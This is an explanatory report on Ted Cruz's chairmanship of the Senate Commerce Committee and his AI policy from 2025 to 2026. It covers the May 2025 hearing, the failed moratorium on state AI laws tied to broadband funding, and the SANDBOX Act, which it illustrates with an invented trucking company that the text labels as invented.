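# Ted Cruz's Chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee and AI Policy, 2025–2026

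## The May 2025 hearing and Cruz's case against AI regulation

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, became chairman of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in January 2025. He used the post to argue that the United States should have few federal rules on artificial intelligence and that federal law should override the rules states were writing. The committee handles most technology bills and oversees the Commerce Department. Kraus (2026) reported in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills fell under its jurisdiction, compared with 16 percent for the next busiest committee.

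A committee chairman decides when to hold hearings and on what subjects, and has the main say over who testifies. He also sets the agenda for markups, the meetings at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. A bill he leaves off the agenda usually doesn't advance.

Cruz cannot do much alone, though. Since January 2025, the committee's ranking member, or senior member from the minority party, has been Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State who chaired the committee before him. Her side's cooperation matters because many bills pass the Senate by unanimous consent, which allows passage without a vote unless a senator objects. Much of the argument between Cruz and Cantwell has been about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject even if it sets few rules of its own.

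### What Cruz and Cantwell wanted before 2025

Cruz had settled on his position well before he became chairman. In a 2023 statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, he opposed licenses for AI developers, a new AI agency and mandatory impact assessments. He wanted the government to enforce existing laws, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and he thought Congress understood AI too poorly to add to them. Fox News' *Kamala Harris roasted for her definition of artificial intelligence* quoted him as saying that AI would "certainly" require a regulatory framework over the coming decades, so his case was partly about timing.

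Cantwell wanted the government to build tools for measuring AI systems. In April 2024 she introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democrat John Hickenlooper, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*. The bill would have written into law the AI Safety Institute, a testing office the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the institute would write voluntary guidelines and tests for advanced models, and that the bill would add shared testbeds with the national laboratories. Cantwell also described the standards as voluntary.

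Cruz still opposed Cantwell's bill and filed dozens of amendments before the markup, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). One would have replaced the bill with a text that included a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in President Biden's 2023 executive order. In his opening statement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*), he accused AI companies of regulatory capture. He said they exaggerate the danger of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud rules that protect them from smaller competitors. The AI news site Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all endorsed Cantwell's bill that week, which gave his accusation some support.

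The committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) shows that this was a voice vote, which did not record individual votes, so the evidence of Cruz's opposition is his speech and his amendments. The committee rejected several of those amendments and adopted at least one, which directed federal agencies to keep certain ideas about race and sex out of their AI policies. The full Senate never passed the bill. Cantwell said in May 2025 that it was among seven AI bills that stalled in the weeks after the 2024 election, and she blamed Cruz for not being ready to negotiate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* shows that she and the same three senators later reintroduced it for the institute under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

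### Four executives and their requests

Cruz held his first big AI hearing as chairman, titled "Winning the AI Race," on May 8, 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) explained that the witnesses were chosen to represent the software, hardware and infrastructure parts of the AI supply chain. They were Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of AI chips; and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, which has a large cloud business and sells AI applications that run on it.

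All four witnesses sell AI or the products and services used to build it. The panel had no independent scientist and no state official, although state law came up repeatedly. Agreement among four suppliers that regulation would hurt is weaker evidence than agreement among four witnesses with different interests.

Most of the witnesses' requests concerned matters such as permits and energy rather than safety rules. Altman wanted faster permits, more electricity and as much of the supply chain as possible in the United States. He told senators he could think of no long-term investment more important than energy. He also wanted rules on training data that would not put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones. Intrator called permitting "excruciating" and worried that a company could build an expensive data center and then be stuck in a state whose laws limited its use. Smith made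 the most specific complaint, that Microsoft typically gets its state and local permits in six to nine months but a federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers takes 18 to 24 months. He also asked for more electricians, AI education and federal money for basic research.

Su asked for domestic chip manufacturing, skilled immigration and export rules simple enough to follow. Export rules directly affected AMD. Brown (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*, reported that the Trump administration's April limits on chip sales to China would cost the company $1.5 billion in revenue over the following months.

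### The 1990s internet as a model

In his opening statement, recorded in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing, Cruz said that Washington had deliberately chosen light regulation for the early internet. He cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access. High investment and productivity growth followed, and he wanted Congress to treat AI the same way.

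Cruz got one detail wrong when he called the 1998 tax law a ten-year moratorium. It initially ran for three years, and Congress renewed it several times before making it permanent in 2016. The error matters a little because Cruz later asked in the hearing about a ten-year limit on state AI laws, and a three-year pause that Congress must revisit is more cautious.

The larger problem is that the 1990s are a mixed precedent for light regulation. Kraus grants that the light approach probably helped, but notes that the same decade also brought the federal antitrust case against Microsoft and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. At the hearing, Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, said that publicly funded research had created the internet and asked whether the Trump administration's cost-cutters would have let that project survive. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman whether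 the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. "I would say not particularly," Altman answered. Moreno also opposed overregulation, but he wanted a framework for children early, which is hard to reconcile with copying the 1990s approach wholesale.

### Europe

Cruz then said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He blamed heavy European regulation for the gap, and cited a European Commission report that EU firms receive only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups. He had raised the same concern about Europe in late 2024, when he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as a foreign agent. In his letter, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially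 Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he warned that European ideas were shaping American AI policy.

The growth comparison is weak evidence for Cruz's case. He attributed the gap to both technology and shale oil and gas, and shale has nothing to do with software rules. Kraus also points out that most of the major EU technology laws came long after American companies had become dominant, so those laws cannot explain that dominance.

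Altman offered better evidence from OpenAI's own experience. He said the company often launches a feature everywhere except the EU and a few other places because of the long process a model must go through there. The months of delay hurt European users, but they don't show what problems the process catches. Intrator complained that each EU member state has its own rules, which makes large investments risky. Kraus also thinks Cruz's argument is strongest here. But this complaint supports having one set of rules across a continent, whether strict or lenient.

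Young, a Republican, asked Smith whether other countries would write their own standards if the United States adopted none. Smith said this had already happened with privacy. Congress never passed a national privacy law, Europe passed two, and most large American companies now follow the European rules at home because running one system is cheaper. "You must do something," he said. He recommended a lightweight approach and credited Cruz with the idea, but by his account, a country that declines to regulate may end up under someone else's regulations.

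### The race with China

Cruz cited competition with China as the reason for urgency. He argued that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that rules that slow American companies help it. No one on the panel disputed that there was a race. When Cruz asked who was winning, Altman said American models were the best but the lead was "not a huge amount of time." Su thought America was ahead in chips but warned that China was catching up because there are many ways to get results without the best hardware. Smith said the race was close and would stay close.

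The witnesses only partly supported Cruz's argument that winning the AI race required less regulation. Intrator said the American weak point was permits and power. Smith said the deciding factor would be whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78 percent of people live in neither the United States nor China, and he repeatedly said that foreign customers needed to trust American products. Safety rules could hurt adoption by delaying products or help it by making them more trustworthy, and nobody at the hearing had evidence on which effect is larger. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected to the race framing itself, saying that the point of winning was for American values to prevail, so the country had to know what it was racing for.

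### Prior approval, and what Altman had said in 2023

Cruz then asked how harmful it would be if America required "heavy-handed prior approval" of AI models, as he said Europe did. He cited SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, as an American example and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated." In fact, the state legislature passed the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

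Altman said prior approval would be "disastrous," and Su agreed. Smith warned against approval requirements at the state level as well, and Intrator described the friction from a patchwork of rules.

Altman had asked for something very close to this two years earlier, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models above a threshold of capability. He also called independent audits very important. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether an agency should issue licenses for these tools and be able to take them away, Altman said yes to both.

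The two answers differ partly because the questions did. Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, and Cruz used the word "heavy-handed" in his question. But requiring a company to get a license before releasing a model is prior approval, heavy-handed or not, so Altman did change his position. He more or less said so to Schatz, explaining that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had grown more afraid of policy going too far. He did not mention that OpenAI had become a far larger business in the meantime.

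Schatz also challenged the premise, saying that no Democrat on the committee was proposing European-style approval. He asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough for now, and Altman said no, some policy was good. Altman also told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense, and told Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process.

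The weakest part of Cruz's case is his opposition to measures much milder than prior approval. In his opening statement, he attacked testing for discrimination and described government guidance on best practices as "something out of Orwell." Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, in an analysis for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, noted that Cruz now seemed to oppose even measures that others would call light touch. The witnesses' fear of licensing is not a reason to oppose a voluntary test or a guidance document, and when Cantwell asked them about standards, most disagreed with Cruz.

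### Cantwell on standards and exports

Cantwell asked whether the country needs NIST to set standards, yes or no. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

Cantwell argued that standards would speed up AI's growth. She compared them to HTTP and TCP/IP, the shared protocols that let computers exchange web pages and data, and said that agreeing on those had made the internet, Cruz's own favorite example, grow faster. Smith corrected her on one point, saying that industry often creates standards first and then brings them to NIST for adoption. She accepted that. Altman later told Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, much the same thing and added that a bad standard can set a field back. Altman and Cantwell differed mostly on how early the government should step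 in.

Cruz said that "standards" is often a code word for regulations. Cantwell's analogy to protocols like TCP/IP covers only part of what she wanted NIST to do, because those protocols make machines compatible and don't test whether a model is dangerous. Voluntary guidance can also become binding. In 2024 Cruz had complained that Biden's order gave NIST the job of guiding other agencies toward standards they could use to regulate. Still, that is a reason to keep the standards voluntary, and Cantwell's bill already described them that way.

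Cruz and Smith were closer on exports. Both wanted the world to buy American AI, and both had urged the Biden administration not to adopt its "diffusion rule," which would have capped sales of advanced chips to many countries, including some allies. President Trump was about to rescind the rule, and Cruz acknowledged that some restrictions could remain without it. Smith, though friendly to Cruz's approach, proposed dropping the caps but keeping security conditions: trusted operators, protection against diversion of chips to China, and precautions against catastrophic uses such as designing a biological weapon.

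Cantwell's version involved more diplomacy. She wanted American technology to become the world's "open" standard, meaning roughly an architecture that other countries could build on and that had no back door for any government. She proposed a "Tech NATO" of five advanced democracies that would tell others which suppliers to trust, and she wanted any country that bought American chips to give American cloud companies access. Intrator answered that countries outside the five would still want AI and would buy what they could get. Cantwell also criticized Trump's tariffs for making enemies of possible allies, and said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* that export controls "are not a trade strategy."

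The hearing offered plenty of material for a joint bill on exports or infrastructure. In an opinion piece two days later, Carvao (2025) thought the debate had matured but complained that individual political platforms were taking priority over coalition building.

### A sandbox, and a question about the states

Cruz promised to soon introduce a bill creating a regulatory sandbox, a program that waives or changes specified rules for approved applicants, for a limited time and under agreed conditions. He said he was modeling it on how Congress and President Clinton approached the early internet, although, as the IAPP analysis noted, the 1990s internet never had a regulatory sandbox as such. He also said the bill would prevent "needless state overregulation." The witnesses had no bill text to respond to, and the idea received little scrutiny at the hearing.

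The hearing tested Cruz's argument about state regulation a little more than the rest of his case. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked Altman about a patchwork of state rules, and he said complying with 50 different sets would be very difficult. None of the other witnesses disagreed. In his last question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation, or some other form of preemption. The Senate took up a moratorium on state AI laws a few weeks later.

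In Lima-Strong's transcript, no witness endorses the ten-year learning period. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Su wanted an aligned federal approach "with really thoughtful regulation," and Intrator agreed with both of them. Smith came closest to an endorsement, saying the country needed time, but he also said the federal government should be able to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews." He may only have meant that the federal government should handle these matters instead of California, but that would still involve federal review of models before their release.

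## The attempt to stop states regulating AI

Within a week of the May hearing, House Republicans put a blunter version of Cruz's "learning period" into their budget bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI, whether existing or new, for ten years. The ban also covered "automated decision systems," a category broad enough to include statistical software whose scores or recommendations materially influence human decisions.

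The ban exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treat AI the same way as other software doing a comparable job. The House later added an exemption for criminal law. It passed the budget bill by one vote on May 22, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into 'big, beautiful bill' could be deleted*.

### Fitting the ban into a budget bill

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had 53 seats. Reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills, needs only a simple majority. However, the Senate's Byrd Rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to a policy goal. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule. Senator Moreno supported the House ban but told Fortune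 (2025) he was unsure it could get through Senate procedure.

Arnold and Bullock (2025) explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a policy can survive the Byrd Rule if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. The House version of the moratorium came with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems. Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that nobody could seriously call a ban on state laws a necessary condition of that spending.

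Cruz's solution was to tie the ban to federal funding for states. His June 5 version, reproduced in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal program that gives states grants for internet access. It let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure but denied the money to any state that enforced AI laws during the next ten years. Cantwell and the committee's other Democrats asked for a markup of the budget text on June 11, but Cruz did not hold one.

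The parliamentarian advised on June 21 that the provision complied with the Byrd Rule, CFO Dive reported. On June 25 Cruz published revised text that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause." That night he and Cantwell met the parliamentarian, who had new concerns, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. She gave her final advice on June 27. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that Senate Democrats announced the pause could stay only if its conditions applied to just the new $500 million. Cruz declared, "The issue is settled," and treated the same ruling as a victory.

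The last version, announced on Sunday, June 29, was a deal with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had co-sponsored Cantwell's 2024 bill and become a leading critic of the moratorium. The full text, which Blackburn's office published as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years. It also exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

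### How much broadband money was at risk

Cruz said a state would risk only its share of the new money. In the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, he described the pause as voluntary and said it would bind a state "if - and only if" the state took part of the $500 million. His office told Broadband Breakfast, for *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025), that the government had already obligated (legally committed) all the older BEAD money to the states, and that the Congressional Budget Office agreed with its reading.

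Cantwell said the whole $42.45 billion was at risk. The older money was committed but mostly not yet paid out, and states had not passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. Her memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, used the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring some businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. She argued that even if Utah refused the new money, it would have to certify compliance with the pause before passing on any of the $317 million. The Commerce Department could also withdraw its commitment of the money, or "deobligate" it, and attach the pause when handing it out again.

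The answer depends on the draft. The June 25 text gave Cantwell considerable support. It withheld "amounts made available to carry out this section" from states and their contractors if they did not comply. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that "this section" is the law governing the entire BEAD program. Bullock and Arnold read the same draft more narrowly in *The AI Moratorium* (2025). They thought a state that refused the new money was mostly safe, but a state that took it and then broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its whole BEAD grant.

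The later drafts fixed much of what Cantwell had complained about. In the compromise text, the certification and the penalty apply only to states that receive some of the new $500 million. But the penalty is still the loss of "grant funds awarded" to the state, and the text doesn't limit this to the new funds. By June 30, Cruz's office was saying that states could lose BEAD money only if they took the extra funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). That is a narrower claim than saying only the $500 million was ever at stake.

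The bill reserved $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk discounts. If the Commerce Department had divided the other $475 million in the same proportions as the original program, Utah, for example, would have received about $3.5 million, and accepting it would have put $317 million at risk.

Cantwell's remaining argument was that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to take the money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did. The compromise text did not clearly give him that power. But Lutnick gave her reason to worry when he wrote online that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end the chaos of 50 state laws, which a truly optional program could do only if every state joined.

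### Tennessee's voice law under each version

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects singers and everyone else against unauthorized imitations of their voice or likeness. It makes people liable for using an imitation without permission or for distributing software whose main purpose is making such imitations. Blackburn feared the moratorium would block the act. Cruz told Privacy Daily that his text did not affect it "in any way" (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025).

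Under the House wording, the act would have needed an exception, because states could not impose civil liability on AI. The most relevant exception covered general laws that treat AI like comparable software. The act's rule against using someone's voice has a reasonable claim to that exception, since it applies however the imitator makes the recording. The rule about software has a weaker claim. Its wording isn't limited to AI, but in practice the software that clones voices is AI, and there may be no comparable product to treat the same way.

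Cruz's June versions dropped the comparison with other software and exempted requirements under "a generally applicable law." His confidence about Tennessee makes sense if the act counts as an ordinary law about a person's rights over their own image, but less if a court considers that Tennessee passed it to deal with AI.

The compromise names voice and likeness laws as examples of generally applicable laws, but its exemption covers laws that address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." In a second commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They also thought the punctuation made the test apply to every kind of law on the list. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* disagreed, arguing that the new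 wording merely clarified an existing exemption and that states were more likely to stretch the exemption than to lose it.

R Street left out one good argument. Courts try not to read a law in a way that makes part of it pointless, and there is little point in naming voice laws as exempt if every modern voice law then fails. Even so, the drafters wrote "undue *or* disproportionate," so a law could be entirely justified and still be disproportionate if most of its burden fell on AI. Tennessee would at least have faced a lawsuit over the question, since Bullock and Arnold concluded that companies could probably enforce the pause in court themselves. If Tennessee had refused the money, the final text would not have affected the ELVIS Act.

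### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the pause mainly argued that AI companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. AI products cross state lines, so a strict law in one large state can shape what a company sells everywhere. In his summary, Cruz argued that no single state should "have the power to set AI rules for the entire country," and that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

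This argument often focused on small companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that conflicting rules most hurt businesses without the resources to navigate them, and the American Innovators Network, a startup group, called state-by-state compliance a complete barrier to entry. Both statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, along with endorsements from manufacturers, retailers and conservative groups such as the Club for Growth. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the pause as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and reported that White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks had backed it.

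Conflicting state rules do impose costs, but the number of state AI laws is easy to exaggerate. R Street wrote of more than 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up," but most of these were bills that states had not enacted. The problem of conflicting rules is also a stronger argument for a single set of federal rules than for a pause with no federal rules to replace the state ones. Several backers, including the National Retail Federation, said the pause would give Congress time to write national standards, but the bill did not require Congress to write them.

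The Byrd Rule made this problem worse. To keep the pause in a budget bill, Cruz had to make it a condition of a grant, which states could refuse. California, whose laws worried Cruz most, could have given up its share of the $500 million and kept regulating. A voluntary pause was therefore unlikely to end the patchwork of state laws.

### Governors, state lawmakers and child-safety groups

Opposition came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* listed 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general as opponents of the provision. Cantwell's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025) also listed 260 state lawmakers, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the AI company Anthropic.

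State officials mostly objected that Congress was taking away their laws and offering nothing in return. Cruz faced this objection in his own state, where Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a sweeping AI law. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the law would probably jeopardize Texas's share of the new money, and that John Cornyn, the state's other senator, was concerned. State Senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, called the provision "federal overreach" and said it would stop Texas from enforcing protections against AI-generated child pornography. Cruz's side replied that laws on such material were safe because they were technology-neutral. But a law specifically about AI images is not technology-neutral, and Cruz's Senate text had left out the House's explicit exemption for criminal law.

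Child-safety groups saw the same flaw in the compromise. A coalition of more than 130 organizations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, argued that recent child-safety laws burden AI systems "by design" because legislators wrote them to address harms from algorithms. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, said the senators had developed the new language without its input.

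Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids." Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally stops courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post, so someone defamed in a post can usually sue the person who wrote it but not the platform. The law also protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. Critics in both parties say it lets social media companies avoid responsibility for harm to children. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Cantwell warned that companies would use the burden test to fight thousands of pending lawsuits, including cases that state attorneys general had brought against Meta over addictive design.

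The pause could have gone further than Section 230, which mainly concerns what other people post, by shielding a company's own systems, including the algorithms that choose what a teenager sees. It was weaker in other ways, since it would have lasted five years and applied only in states that took the money. It also restricted enforcement by state and local governments, so it is unclear whether it would have stopped a family from suing under state law.

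Cantwell's list of threatened laws also mixed strong and weak examples. Colorado's law on AI discrimination was an obvious target. Her claim about robocall laws, some of them decades old, was weaker, because a machine that dials numbers in order is hard to describe as an automated decision system.

### The deal collapses

Cruz needed Blackburn because the vote looked close. Axios calculated that four Republicans would be enough to remove the pause if every Democrat voted with them. The Texas Tribune had named Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as especially outspoken Republican opponents. Winning Blackburn back might have produced a tie, which would have defeated an amendment to remove the pause. Even a tie was doubtful, since Susan Collins of Maine later co-sponsored the amendment.

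Blackburn withdrew from the deal after about a day, on June 30, during a marathon session of votes on the budget bill. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the whole provision. According to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, she argued on the floor that Congress had failed to pass laws on privacy and AI while the states had passed theirs.

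Cruz formally offered the compromise early on July 1, and it was then withdrawn (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). He said President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" and blamed "outside interests" for its failure. He then urged the Senate to accept Blackburn's amendment and suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios reported.

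The amendment passed 99–1. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. The Senate passed the budget bill 51–50 later that day, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The bill Trump signed on July 4 did not include the pause.

The result is poor evidence that 99 senators opposed preemption. Once Cruz gave up, voting to keep the provision could not save it and would have been easy to attack in a campaign. A vote a day earlier might have been nearly even. The margin still shows that almost no Republican thought this version worth defending on the record, even though the president supported it.

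Blackburn and Cantwell both rejected a pause on state laws with no federal protections to replace them, but Blackburn did not oppose preemption itself. In her statement, she said Congress should not block state laws until it passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. By March 2026 she was promoting a draft bill to create "one federal rulebook for AI," as Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reported. Cantwell said after the vote that removing the pause would let senators work together on a federal framework.

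### Later attempts

Republicans tried again in November 2025, when House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly encouraged them, but they dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected.

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, with Cruz beside him in the Oval Office, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed his advisers to draft a national standard for Congress to consider. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so the order's direct effect depended largely on the courts.

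The order also directed the Commerce Department to deny some leftover BEAD money to states whose AI laws it judged too onerous. Cantwell had warned of something similar in June. She read Cruz's final text too broadly, but she was right that the administration would be willing to use broadband money to pressure states over their AI laws.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would not override state laws on how people use or deploy AI, so at least the part of Tennessee's act about using an imitated voice should survive. Unlike Cruz's pause, the draft also included federal safety duties for the largest developers.

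Some opponents of the moratorium were still dissatisfied with the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law.

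## The September 2025 framework and the SANDBOX Act

On September 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Senate removed the pause on state AI laws, Cruz released a broader, five-part framework for AI legislation. He also released a bill, the SANDBOX Act, that would carry out a piece of the first part. The framework itself is a statement of aims. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) called it the "broad strokes" of a plan. Cruz called it "a starting point for discussion" at a hearing that morning, according to the printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026).

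### The five parts

The framework asks Congress to:

1. Promote innovation and growth by creating a regulatory sandbox, speeding up permits for AI infrastructure, and opening federal datasets to companies that train AI models.
2. Protect free speech by stopping government censorship, including "jawboning," in which officials informally pressure companies to remove content.
3. Prevent a patchwork of rules by setting federal standards that limit state AI laws, and by countering foreign regulation of Americans.
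4. Stop harmful uses of AI by updating the laws against scams that impersonate people, and by extending the principles of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law on sexual images, to protect schoolchildren.
5. Defend human dignity by giving bioethics a larger role in federal policy and opposing the use of AI for eugenics.

Most of the framework is deregulation, but the fourth part would add rules. Digital Liberty, an advocacy group wary of regulation, accepted that part in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* because it was limited to narrow "things that should be crimes." Kraus found the last two parts hard to interpret. The TAKE IT DOWN Act already protects schoolchildren from sexually explicit deepfakes, so it is unclear what extending it would mean, and the bioethics goals come with little detail.

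The free speech part is hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's policy of buying only AI models free from "top-down ideological bias." At the hearing, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that the policy's vague wording let officials force chatbot makers to adopt conservative views or lose federal contracts. The government has more freedom in choosing what to buy than in regulating speech, but threatening a company's contracts over its chatbot's political slant looks a lot like jawboning.

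The framework builds on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, which urged agencies to set up regulatory sandboxes for AI. Cruz had already promised a sandbox bill in May. At the hearing, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told Cruz that the executive branch could do only so much on its own and said he wanted to help turn the idea into law.

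### What the bill could waive

The *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750), a 2025 Senate bill, would direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to run a program that gives companies temporary exemptions from particular federal regulations. The exemptions could cover almost any federal agency rule or guidance document, including rules that Congress expressly ordered the agency to write, but not federal statutes or state laws. The National Consumer Law Center overlooked the distinction between regulations and statutes in its *Letter opposing S.2750*, which described the bill as allowing "waivers of federal law."

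Kraus reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they denied someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. The bill could waive the regulation that imposes this requirement, but lenders would still have to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statute that also entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons.

Almost any business that uses AI could apply. An applicant must be under federal jurisdiction and either have a US business or plan to set one up within 180 days of joining the program. Its product or business method only has to use AI "in whole or in part," and the rule it wants waived doesn't have to be about AI. The bill has no size limit, so large companies such as Microsoft could apply as well as startups. OSTP could also apply for a waiver that it thinks would advance AI, and any company could then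 ask to use that waiver.

### One application from start to finish

Prairie Freight, an invented company, runs self-driving trucks with nobody aboard. A federal safety rule requires the driver of a truck stopped on a highway to put out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, within ten minutes. Prairie Freight's trucks have no driver to do this, so the company wants to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Suppose Congress had passed the bill and OSTP had opened the program on January 1, 2027.

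Prairie Freight applies on March 1, 2027. It must identify the rule, explain why it needs the waiver and for how long, and disclose any criminal convictions of the company or its senior managers. It must also describe the foreseeable risks to health, property and fair dealing, say how it will reduce them, and explain why the benefits outweigh them. The benefits can include jobs, innovation or the efficiency of Prairie Freight's own business.

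OSTP has 14 days, until March 15, to send the application to the Department of Transportation. The department must consult outside experts and companies, weigh the benefits against the risks, and answer within 90 days, by June 13. It can ask for one 30-day extension. If the department doesn't answer, OSTP presumes it has no objection and may go ahead, so an understaffed agency could lose its chance to object by missing a deadline.

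If the department decides that brighter lights would be acceptable, Prairie Freight gets 60 days to revise its application, and the department gets up to 60 more to review it. If the department refuses outright, it has to explain what harm the waiver could cause, how likely the harm is, and why it couldn't approve the application in part.

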